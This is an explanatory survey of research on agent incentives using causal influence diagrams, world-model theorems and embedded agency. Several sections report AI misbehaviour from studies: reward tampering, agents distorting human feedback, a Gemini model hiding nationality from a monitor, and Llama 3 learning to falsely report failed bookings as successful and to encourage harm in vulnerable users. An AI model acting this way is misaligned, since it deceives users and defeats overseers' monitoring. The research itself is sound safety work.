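The tests apply to an agent that makes one decision, D. Two of them use a reduced graph, which leaves out the information links from observations that an optimal agent can always ignore.

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it knew X before choosing? | With an arrow X → D added, some path from X to a utility node downstream of D is open, given D and the agent's other observations |
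| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also choose how X behaves? | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | The graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

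The last concept has the least obvious definition. Write U(X_d) for the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. An instrumental control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Suppose the mouse on ice takes one sniff before it moves. The diagram then contains the paths cheese → smell → D and D → position → U, along with arrows from cheese to U and from slipping to position. Slipping has value of information, as in the earlier calculation, and also value of control, because the mouse would benefit from preventing slips. But the mouse has no instrumental control incentive on slipping, because its decision doesn't affect whether it slips. It does have one on its position, because going right succeeds with probability 0.70, and this would fall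 to 0.30 if the mouse still chose right but ended up wherever going left would have put it.

A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of probabilities and utilities produces it. The mouse's graph admits a response incentive on the cheese, through the smell. But a single sniff that is accurate 80% of the time doesn't change the mouse's choice, so the incentive is absent. It appears only when accuracy is above 90%.

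All four tests are sound, meaning that a graph that fails a test never has the corresponding incentive, whatever probabilities and utilities are assigned to it. For value of information, this follows from d-separation, since X then gives no further information about any utility the agent can affect. For response incentives and value of control, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the useless observations, and under that policy a change in X can't affect the decision or the utility, respectively. For instrumental control, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility.

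The tests are also complete, so no test using only the graph could do better. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing, for every graph that passes, a model with the incentive. An open path alone doesn't guarantee the incentive, because X can be correlated with utility without affecting which action is best. For the cheese's value of information, one such model removes the ice, makes the smell uninformative, and puts the cheese on either side with equal probability. The mouse then always succeeds if it knows where the cheese is, and succeeds half the time if it doesn't.

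### A grade predictor and race

In the paper's first example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its objective is accuracy. In this hypothetical population, race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education and later grades, but gender affects none of these.

Gender is useless for predicting grades, so the reduced graph omits its information link. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions.

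Removing the high school from the model's inputs removes the path, but it also lowers the model's accuracy. Suppose there are two equally large racial groups and two schools. The stronger school takes 80% of one group and 30% of the other. At that school, 70% of students get high grades, compared with 40% at the other school. With the school as an input, the model is right 65.5% of the time. Without it, the model should predict a high grade for everyone, and is right 56.5% of the time.

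The redesign also gives race a value of information. When the model had the school as an input, race added no information about grades. Now, knowing race would raise the model's accuracy to 57.5%. If another input correlates with race, using that input could make the model more accurate, so developers should check for value of information as well as response incentives.

Value of information can also distinguish two decision-makers who use the same data for different purposes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a well-known case at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. One university might use applicants' choice of department to fill its places, while another might use it to covertly reduce the number of women it admits. Gender affects admission through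 department choice in both cases, but only the second university might benefit from knowing an applicant's gender.

### A recommender and its users' opinions

In the second case, a system chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. It has a model of the user's original opinions, and the posts it shows can influence the user's later opinions. The problematic path posts → influenced opinions → clicks gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. The original opinions have value of control but no such incentive, since the posts can't affect opinions the user already held before seeing them.

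For example, suppose the user clicks on 50% of mild posts. They would click on 40% of polarising posts if their opinions stayed the same, but on 70% once the posts have changed their opinions. A system that maximises clicks shows the polarising posts.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The mild posts now score 0.50 and the polarising ones 0.40. The system still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, as its designers want, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward. However, the model has to predict the original user's clicks. If developers train it on people who have already read a run of polarising posts, it may predict 0.70 for those posts, and the system will choose them again. Developers can avoid this by training the model on clicks for posts shown one at a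 time.

### Objectives that leave out some paths

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective scores each action a by

E[U(a, Z_default)]

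where Z is the delicate part, and Z_default is how it would have developed under some default action. The action can still earn reward through every other path. The recommender's predicted clicks are a special case in which the default is that opinions stay as they are.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It doesn't aim to keep the person on the path or to help them out of the river.

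Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences drifted even when the articles were chosen at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

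The method also requires developers to know the causal graph, observe at least part of the delicate state, and decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical question. When there is more than one time step, experiments can't determine the path-specific effects without further assumptions, so developers need a simulator or an approximation.

### Comparing training schemes

The same diagrams can represent a whole training method. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses them to compare proposals for safe AI that their inventors had described in different terms.

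The usual diagram of reinforcement learning treats the reward function as fixed. But a reward function is a program, and an agent might be able to change it. Adding the reward function to the diagram as a variable shows the path action → reward function → reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a version of Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves let the player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. One remedy is for the agent to simulate the results of its plans and score them with its current reward function, so that rewriting the function doesn't improve a plan's score.

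Diagrams show a difference between two similar-looking methods for learning human preferences. In reward modelling, which RLHF uses, the path from preferences to reward runs through people's feedback, so an agent can gain reward by distorting that feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends directly on the person's preferences. The person's actions are only evidence about those preferences, so misleading actions don't change the reward.

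A system that answers questions can also have an incentive to influence the world. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors may panic and make the prediction true. The path in the diagram is answer → world → reward. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle breaks this path with a coin flip, so that the answer can affect the world only when the reward doesn't depend on the answer. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was correct.

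A newer scheme, MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to training over many steps. It trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that later follow from it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on those of the current step. However, a MONA agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good.

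### Do trained systems follow these incentives?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored roughly as high as possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its reward.

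The model encoded nationality indirectly both when a monitor penalised any mention of it and when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The incentive therefore explains why the model used nationality, but not why it concealed this.

The path returned in one version of the experiment, where the overseer set its approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The first step could then earn approval by influencing the copy's decision, and the model again learned to encode nationality.

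MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to exploit the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up ratings. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this. It did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it treated the others appropriately. In the diagram's terms, it had learned to influence users' beliefs and to respond to signs of gullibility.

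All these experiments deliberately included a way to benefit from the unwanted behaviour. They show that ordinary training can find such opportunities, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in real products.

### What the graph leaves out

A diagram that leaves out a variable can also miss a path. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. A recommender that records only clicks represents them identically, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram with only the recorded clicks has no node for the users' interests, so it can't show an incentive to change those interests. When Kasirzadeh and Evans added that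 node, the incentive appeared. In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently polarised users early on, which made them easier to please later.

Everitt and colleagues reply in *Agent Incentives* that developers often know the relevant arrows because they designed the agent and its objective. This is more plausible for arrows involving the reward function than for those involving users' minds. When the structure is uncertain, the analyst can repeat the tests on several plausible graphs. Relations that change over time are harder to represent in a diagram, since one event may determine whether another variable has any effect. Decision trees can represent this, but they quickly become large.

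The graph doesn't give the strength of an incentive either, because it leaves out the numbers. The recommender's diagram is the same whether changing a user's opinions adds 30 percentage points to the click rate or 0.01. The 2019 paper on understanding incentives suggests, by analogy with a theorem about d-separation, that when a graph admits an incentive, the agent will nearly always have it. The mouse example fits this suggestion for instrumental control, since the mouse's incentive to control its position disappears only if it slips exactly half the time or considers both sides equally likely to have the cheese. But the suggestion fails for value of information, because a sniff has no value to the mouse across the whole range of accuracies from 50% to 90%.

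The tests are more complicated for agents with several decisions, because a later decision may make an earlier observation unnecessary. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete test for graphs in which the agent remembers enough of what mattered earlier. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) works towards one for the remaining graphs.

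The assumption of optimal behaviour is also unrealistic. But according to the 2019 papers, systems approach optimal behaviour as they become more capable, so it indicates what they are being pushed towards. A system with frozen weights no longer receives rewards, but *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* argues that it still acts as if it were maximising its training reward.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) shows why this last step can fail even for a perfectly capable agent. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. Reporting whether the code is correct earns full reward, and so does predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if a training method does not distinguish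 between agents that are optimal in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training objective will reproduce them.

A diagram with correctness as the utility would then show the wrong incentives for the trained model, even though the diagram fits all the training data. Developers might avoid this by rewarding honesty directly, using evidence from inside the model about what it believes. Friedl and colleagues leave developing such methods to future work.

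## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of the world

In most of the earlier examples, the mouse plans with an explicit model that includes the probability of slipping and the likely position of the cheese. Developers can also train a system only to act well, without building in a model. Several theorems give conditions under which an observer could work out how the environment behaves from such a system's choices alone. Whether the system therefore has a model of its environment is a harder question.

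### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives an early argument that control requires a model. A regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of how much the outcome varies. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Its actions are then a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

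To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

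This argument doesn't require the action to depend on the state. A mouse that never leaves the middle square never gets the cheese, so its outcome has zero entropy. By Conant and Ashby's definition, it is an optimal regulator, and its "model" assigns the same action to every position of the cheese. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, though these are more complex than necessary. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem's definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one, and that the theorem therefore isn't even evidence that agents need internal models.

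John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator must store information before it learns which task it faces, so it has to keep whatever any of the tasks might require. More recent theorems also rely on variety in either the environment or the agent's goals.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes one decision in an environment described by a causal Bayesian network. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or swapping its values, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy.

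"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" considers interventions that change a variable in the agent's environment in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. It proves that if the agent has no regret after any such intervention or random mixture of interventions, its choices almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. This model may omit weak causal links.

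The proof mixes interventions until the agent's decision changes. Suppose a cook brings cheese to a mouse through either a left or a right door, and the floor is dry. An observer wants to know p, the probability that the cheese ends up on the right if someone makes the cook use the right door. The observer can't see the cook or the cheese, but knows that the mouse wants cheese and can watch which way the mouse goes.

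If the cook is made to use the right door, the mouse goes right. If someone puts the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left. Now suppose a random device picks the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise, and the mouse knows q. Let p be the probability that the cheese is on the right when the cook is made to use the right door. The cheese is then on the right with probability qp overall, so the mouse should go right only if qp is above ½. If the mouse changes direction at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

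The observer can repeat this for the left door, mixing in an intervention that puts the cheese on the right. If the result is 0.2, the door must affect where the cheese ends up. The observer has then learned about a causal arrow and two probabilities without the mouse reporting any of them. If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, and the observer can only tell that p is between 0.76 and 0.84.

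These conditions are demanding because the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. The proof also excludes environments where the agent's decision affects its utility by changing another variable, so it doesn't cover the mouse on ice. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit both "the door affects the cheese" and "the cheese affects the door", no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with every intervention.

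### Pursuing many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The agent can see the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an estimate, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal requires several of these in order, and its depth is how many there are. A composite goal offers alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every composite goal up to that depth,

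P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

To recover a transition probability, an observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the mouse on ice lands on the right after choosing right, and the mouse can return to the middle and try again. The mouse gets this composite goal:

- move left as a signal, then make ten tries and land on the right at most k times, or
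- move right as a signal, then make ten tries and land on the right more than k times.

The mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75, so the chances of success are:

| k | At most k | More than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | more than k |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | more than k |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | at most k |

The observer raises k until the mouse switches to "at most k", subtracts ½ from that k, and divides the result by the number of tries. An optimal mouse switches at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 7.5 / 10 = 0.75, and this happens to be exactly right.

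A mouse with δ = 0.25 may pick the worse alternative if its chance of success is at least three quarters of the better one's. The two chances are that close at k = 7 but not at k = 6 or 8, so the mouse switches at 7 or 8, and the estimate is 0.65 or 0.75. With 100 tries, the mouse switches at k = 74, 75 or 76, and the estimate is between 0.735 and 0.755.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

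|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the mouse with δ = 0.25, the bound is 0.16 at depth 21 (ten tries) and 0.05 at depth 201 (100 tries). Quadrupling the depth roughly halves the bound. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must reveal an accurate model if it maintains that failure rate on deep enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the bound for the mouse would reach 0.05 at depth 1,501.

The bound is less informative about rare events. At depth 201 and δ = 0.25, the error bound for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.004, so an agent could meet the conditions while acting as if the event never happened.

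An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model in this sense, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work. A mouse that only wants to land on the right at its next step chooses right whether it keeps its footing 51% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices place no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every immediate goal.

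### Recovering a model in simulation

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The table shows the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of training.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
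| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. Increasing the depth beyond 100 made little difference. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the agent's limited experience.

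However, the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model develops a model anyway.

The recovered model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose the door and the cheese's position both change after each of the mouse's actions. To reach its goals, the mouse needs to know how likely each combination of door and position is, but not whether the door affects the cheese or the cheese affects the door. It would need to know which affects which to cope with someone forcing the cook to use a particular door. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

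### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choice reveals nothing, so Cifuentes requires δ to be below ½. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

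Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The observer can ask whether the mouse would rather aim for several successes in a row or for a single slip. The probability of four successes in a row is 0.75⁴ = 0.32, which is higher than the 0.25 chance of a slip, but the probability of five is only 0.24. An optimal mouse therefore prefers four successes to a slip, and a slip to five successes. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the mouse's probability of keeping its footing is between 0.72 and 0.76.

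The result for hidden states surprisingly holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made enough tries, and may succeed without noticing. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it picks an alternative. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw every state as the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

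In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks the agent to bet on what it will observe after a series of actions. Bets at even odds show only whether the agent should consider an observation more likely than not. Having the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with various known odds reveals the probability itself.

Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs memory. Suppose the mouse takes two sniffs, each accurate 80% of the time, and the second points left. If the first pointed right, the cheese is on the right with probability 0.90, but if the first also pointed left, the probability is 0.36. A mouse that has forgotten the first sniff must bet the same way in both cases. It does best by betting on the right, which loses nothing in the first case but loses 44% of its achievable success rate in the second. The average loss over the two cases is 22%, exactly the minimum Nayebi's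 theorem allows.

For agents that see the true state, Nayebi limits the average regret across goals instead of the regret on every goal. This assumption is more realistic, since even the agents in the 2025 experiment failed at some goals, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The bound on the average error includes a term at least as large as the average regret, and deeper goals don't reduce that term. In a world of 20 states, the transition probabilities average 0.05, so a model that assigned zero to all of them would have an average error of 0.05. If the average regret is also 0.05, the bound doesn't rule out that model.

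### A model that an observer can recover and a model that the agent uses

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it. For example, a mouse's choices might come from a table that lists a first move for every goal. An observer can recover the figure of 0.75 because the entries for ten tries switch at k = 8, but no part of the table represents the ice.

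Editing the mouse's memory would show the difference. If the mouse plans with a stored probability of 0.75, changing it to 0.25 alters every choice that depends on the ice. If the mouse instead looks up its choices in the table, someone would have to rewrite the entry for each of those choices separately.

According to Cifuentes, the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a truly general agent could not store a table for every goal. It would need a more compact way to choose actions, and a world model is an obvious candidate. But the proofs use only a small fraction of these goals, and an agent trained on just those could satisfy them with a table of manageable size. The theorems therefore apply to many agents that are less general than the papers' titles suggest, and the case for an internal model is weaker for those agents.

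Showing that a system uses a model of the world requires evidence from the system's internals. Richens and Everitt cite experiments in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a GPT trained to predict legal Othello moves. When the researchers edited this representation, the GPT's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, the language model in the grid-world study described earlier, because similar edits didn't reliably change its moves.

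Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular. Requiring an agent to respond sensibly when someone edits its model is close to assuming that it adapts well to interventions, and the 2024 theorem implies that an agent that does so has a causal model. The Othello experiments avoid this problem because the researchers observed the response instead of assuming it.

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use the term for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that even a policy can be seen as containing a world model implicitly. If any policy that carries information about its environment counts, the table qualifies. Even so, the newer theorems prove more than Conant and Ashby did. A mouse that never moves would fail most of the goals, and an observer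 can recover a specific number from any mouse that meets the conditions and check it against the ice.

Richens and colleagues hope people can extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. The current procedure estimates one transition at a time, which is feasible with 20 states. But an environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and so about 10¹⁸ possible transitions for each action.

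The procedure also assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives. It infers the agent's model of the world from its behaviour and goal, whereas inverse planning infers the goal from the behaviour and a model of the world. If the observer is wrong about the goal, the recovered model can be wrong too. A mouse that liked to start by moving left would choose "at most k" every time, and the observer would conclude that it almost never lands on the right.

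## Agents that are part of the world they model

In the diagrams so far, the mouse on ice learns about the world only through information links and affects it only through its choice D. Nearly all the earlier formalisms likewise place the agent outside its environment, with fixed inputs and outputs between the two. But a real mouse decides with a brain that is part of the environment. If the cold slows its neurons, the ice influences the decision through a path that the diagram leaves out.

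Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways:

- It has no clear boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't store a complete model of it.
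- It can reason about itself and change itself.
- It consists of the same kinds of parts as everything else, so the environment may contain copies of it.

The standard model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates those weights by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains another AIXI.

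Some of the problems in *Embedded Agency* concern trust, such as how an agent could build a smarter successor that shares its goals. Others arise even when an agent makes a single easy choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of this statement, S:

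(I take the $5 → I get $5) and (I take the $10 → I get $0)

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that no proof should exist, but in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. This leads to trouble:

1. Suppose S has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
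3. If S is provable, S is therefore true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if S is provable, S is true" can also prove S.

So the proof exists, and the agent takes the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and more reasoning won't correct it.

One of the repairs Demski and Garrabrant consider is to have the agent look for short proofs first. The agent then takes the $10, since it can easily prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But if the environment's code is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter, because it doesn't depend on working out what the environment does.

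If an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the division by zero from the earlier discussion of evidential decision theory returns, because the agent gives some actions a probability of zero. A small chance of hardware failure makes the calculation possible, but the results aren't sensible. For example, an agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray damages its circuits will expect going right to end badly, because it would be malfunctioning whenever it did so. The agent can get realistic estimates by deliberately trying each action occasionally, if it faces similar choices often enough.

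Intervening on a computation, as Wentworth does in the factorial example, also avoids the false conditional. If the modeller sets the output of the agent's program to "$10" and reruns everything downstream, the environment pays $10. This works well when one node stands for the decision. When the world also contains a copy of the program, or a prediction of its output, the modeller has to decide whether the intervention changes that copy or prediction too.

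### Newcomb's problem on a mechanised graph

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and its predictions have been right in 99% of past cases.

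MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the problem with mechanism variables:

```
D̃ → D → U
D̃ → P̃ → P → U
```

Here D is the decision, P the prediction and U the payoff. The predictor's mechanism P̃ depends on the agent's decision rule D̃, so D and P have a common cause. The main decision theories perform different operations on this graph:

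- Evidential decision theory conditions on D, which carries information back to D̃ and on to P. One box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and both are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.
- Causal decision theory sets D, which cuts the arrow from D̃. The chance of the million is then the same either way, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
- Functional decision theory sets D̃, which changes both the decision and the prediction. Its figures are $990,000 and $11,000 again.

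In another version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor adds the million only if it predicts that the agent would take one box after seeing the million. Evidential decision theory now recommends taking both, because the agent has seen P, which blocks the path from D back through D̃. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box because it evaluates whole rules without conditioning on what the agent sees, a property called updatelessness. On average, an agent that always takes both boxes wins $11,000, while one that takes a single box if it sees the million and both otherwise wins $990,010.

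In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Physically altering one agent's compiled program changes that agent's rule but not its twin's. An agent using functional decision theory instead considers what would happen if the shared code behaved differently everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation.

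| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | condition on D and observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | set D, condition on observations | both | both | defect |
| Updateless evidential | condition on D̃ | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | set D̃ physically | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | set D̃ logically | one box | one box | cooperate |

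The graph makes the disagreements precise but doesn't settle them. Functional decision theory also has what MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem. An experimenter can estimate the effect of a physical intervention by assigning actions at random, but nobody has described an experiment that measures the effect of a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only observed frequencies.

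Mechanism variables also show when a problem of this kind is contradictory. Suppose the predictor forecasts the action itself, and the agent sees the forecast. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing makes every forecast wrong. The decision and the prediction then depend on each other, forming a cycle in the graph. Making the prediction depend on D̃ instead removes the cycle.

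### Reflective oracles

The predictor may itself be an agent whose choice depends on predicting the first agent's choice. Suppose a cook wants to stop the mouse on ice from getting the cheese, and picks which side to put the cheese on while the mouse is choosing. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ends. The programs in the meeting game avoided this regress by stopping at a fixed depth, but when Bob wanted to avoid Alice, the prediction depended on that depth.

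*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces the regress with a fixed point, a set of predictions that remain correct when everyone acts on them. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

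This last rule prevents the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the rule allows the random answer.

The mouse can use the oracle to choose. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

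(EU(right) − EU(left) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above ½. If the cook puts the cheese on the right with probability c, the expression equals 0.25 + 0.5c, so the mouse goes right when c is above ½ and left when it is below. The cook uses the oracle in the same way and prefers whichever side the mouse is less likely to choose. If the mouse favoured the right, the cook would always choose the left, and then the mouse would go left. The only consistent answers have each of them choosing either side with probability ½.

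This is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Ordinary game theory starts with a list of players, whereas here the cook is part of the mouse's environment. In games with several equilibria, such as the meeting game, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

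The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute one, and in fact no program can. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's chance of answering "yes" to within 0.1. A second program could use it to estimate the chance that the oracle answers "yes" when asked whether this second program outputs 1 with probability above ½. It could then output 0 if the estimate was at least ½, and 1 otherwise. The second program uses no randomness, so the oracle has to answer "yes" or "no" with certainty, and either answer is wrong.

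A program can still make guesses that converge on a reflective oracle's answers, though it cannot compute how close each guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to solve a problem raised by a 1993 result of the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They showed that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to the strategy the other uses. But a player's best strategy may not be on the other's list of possibilities. Adding it changes the other player's best strategy, which may then be missing from the first player's list.

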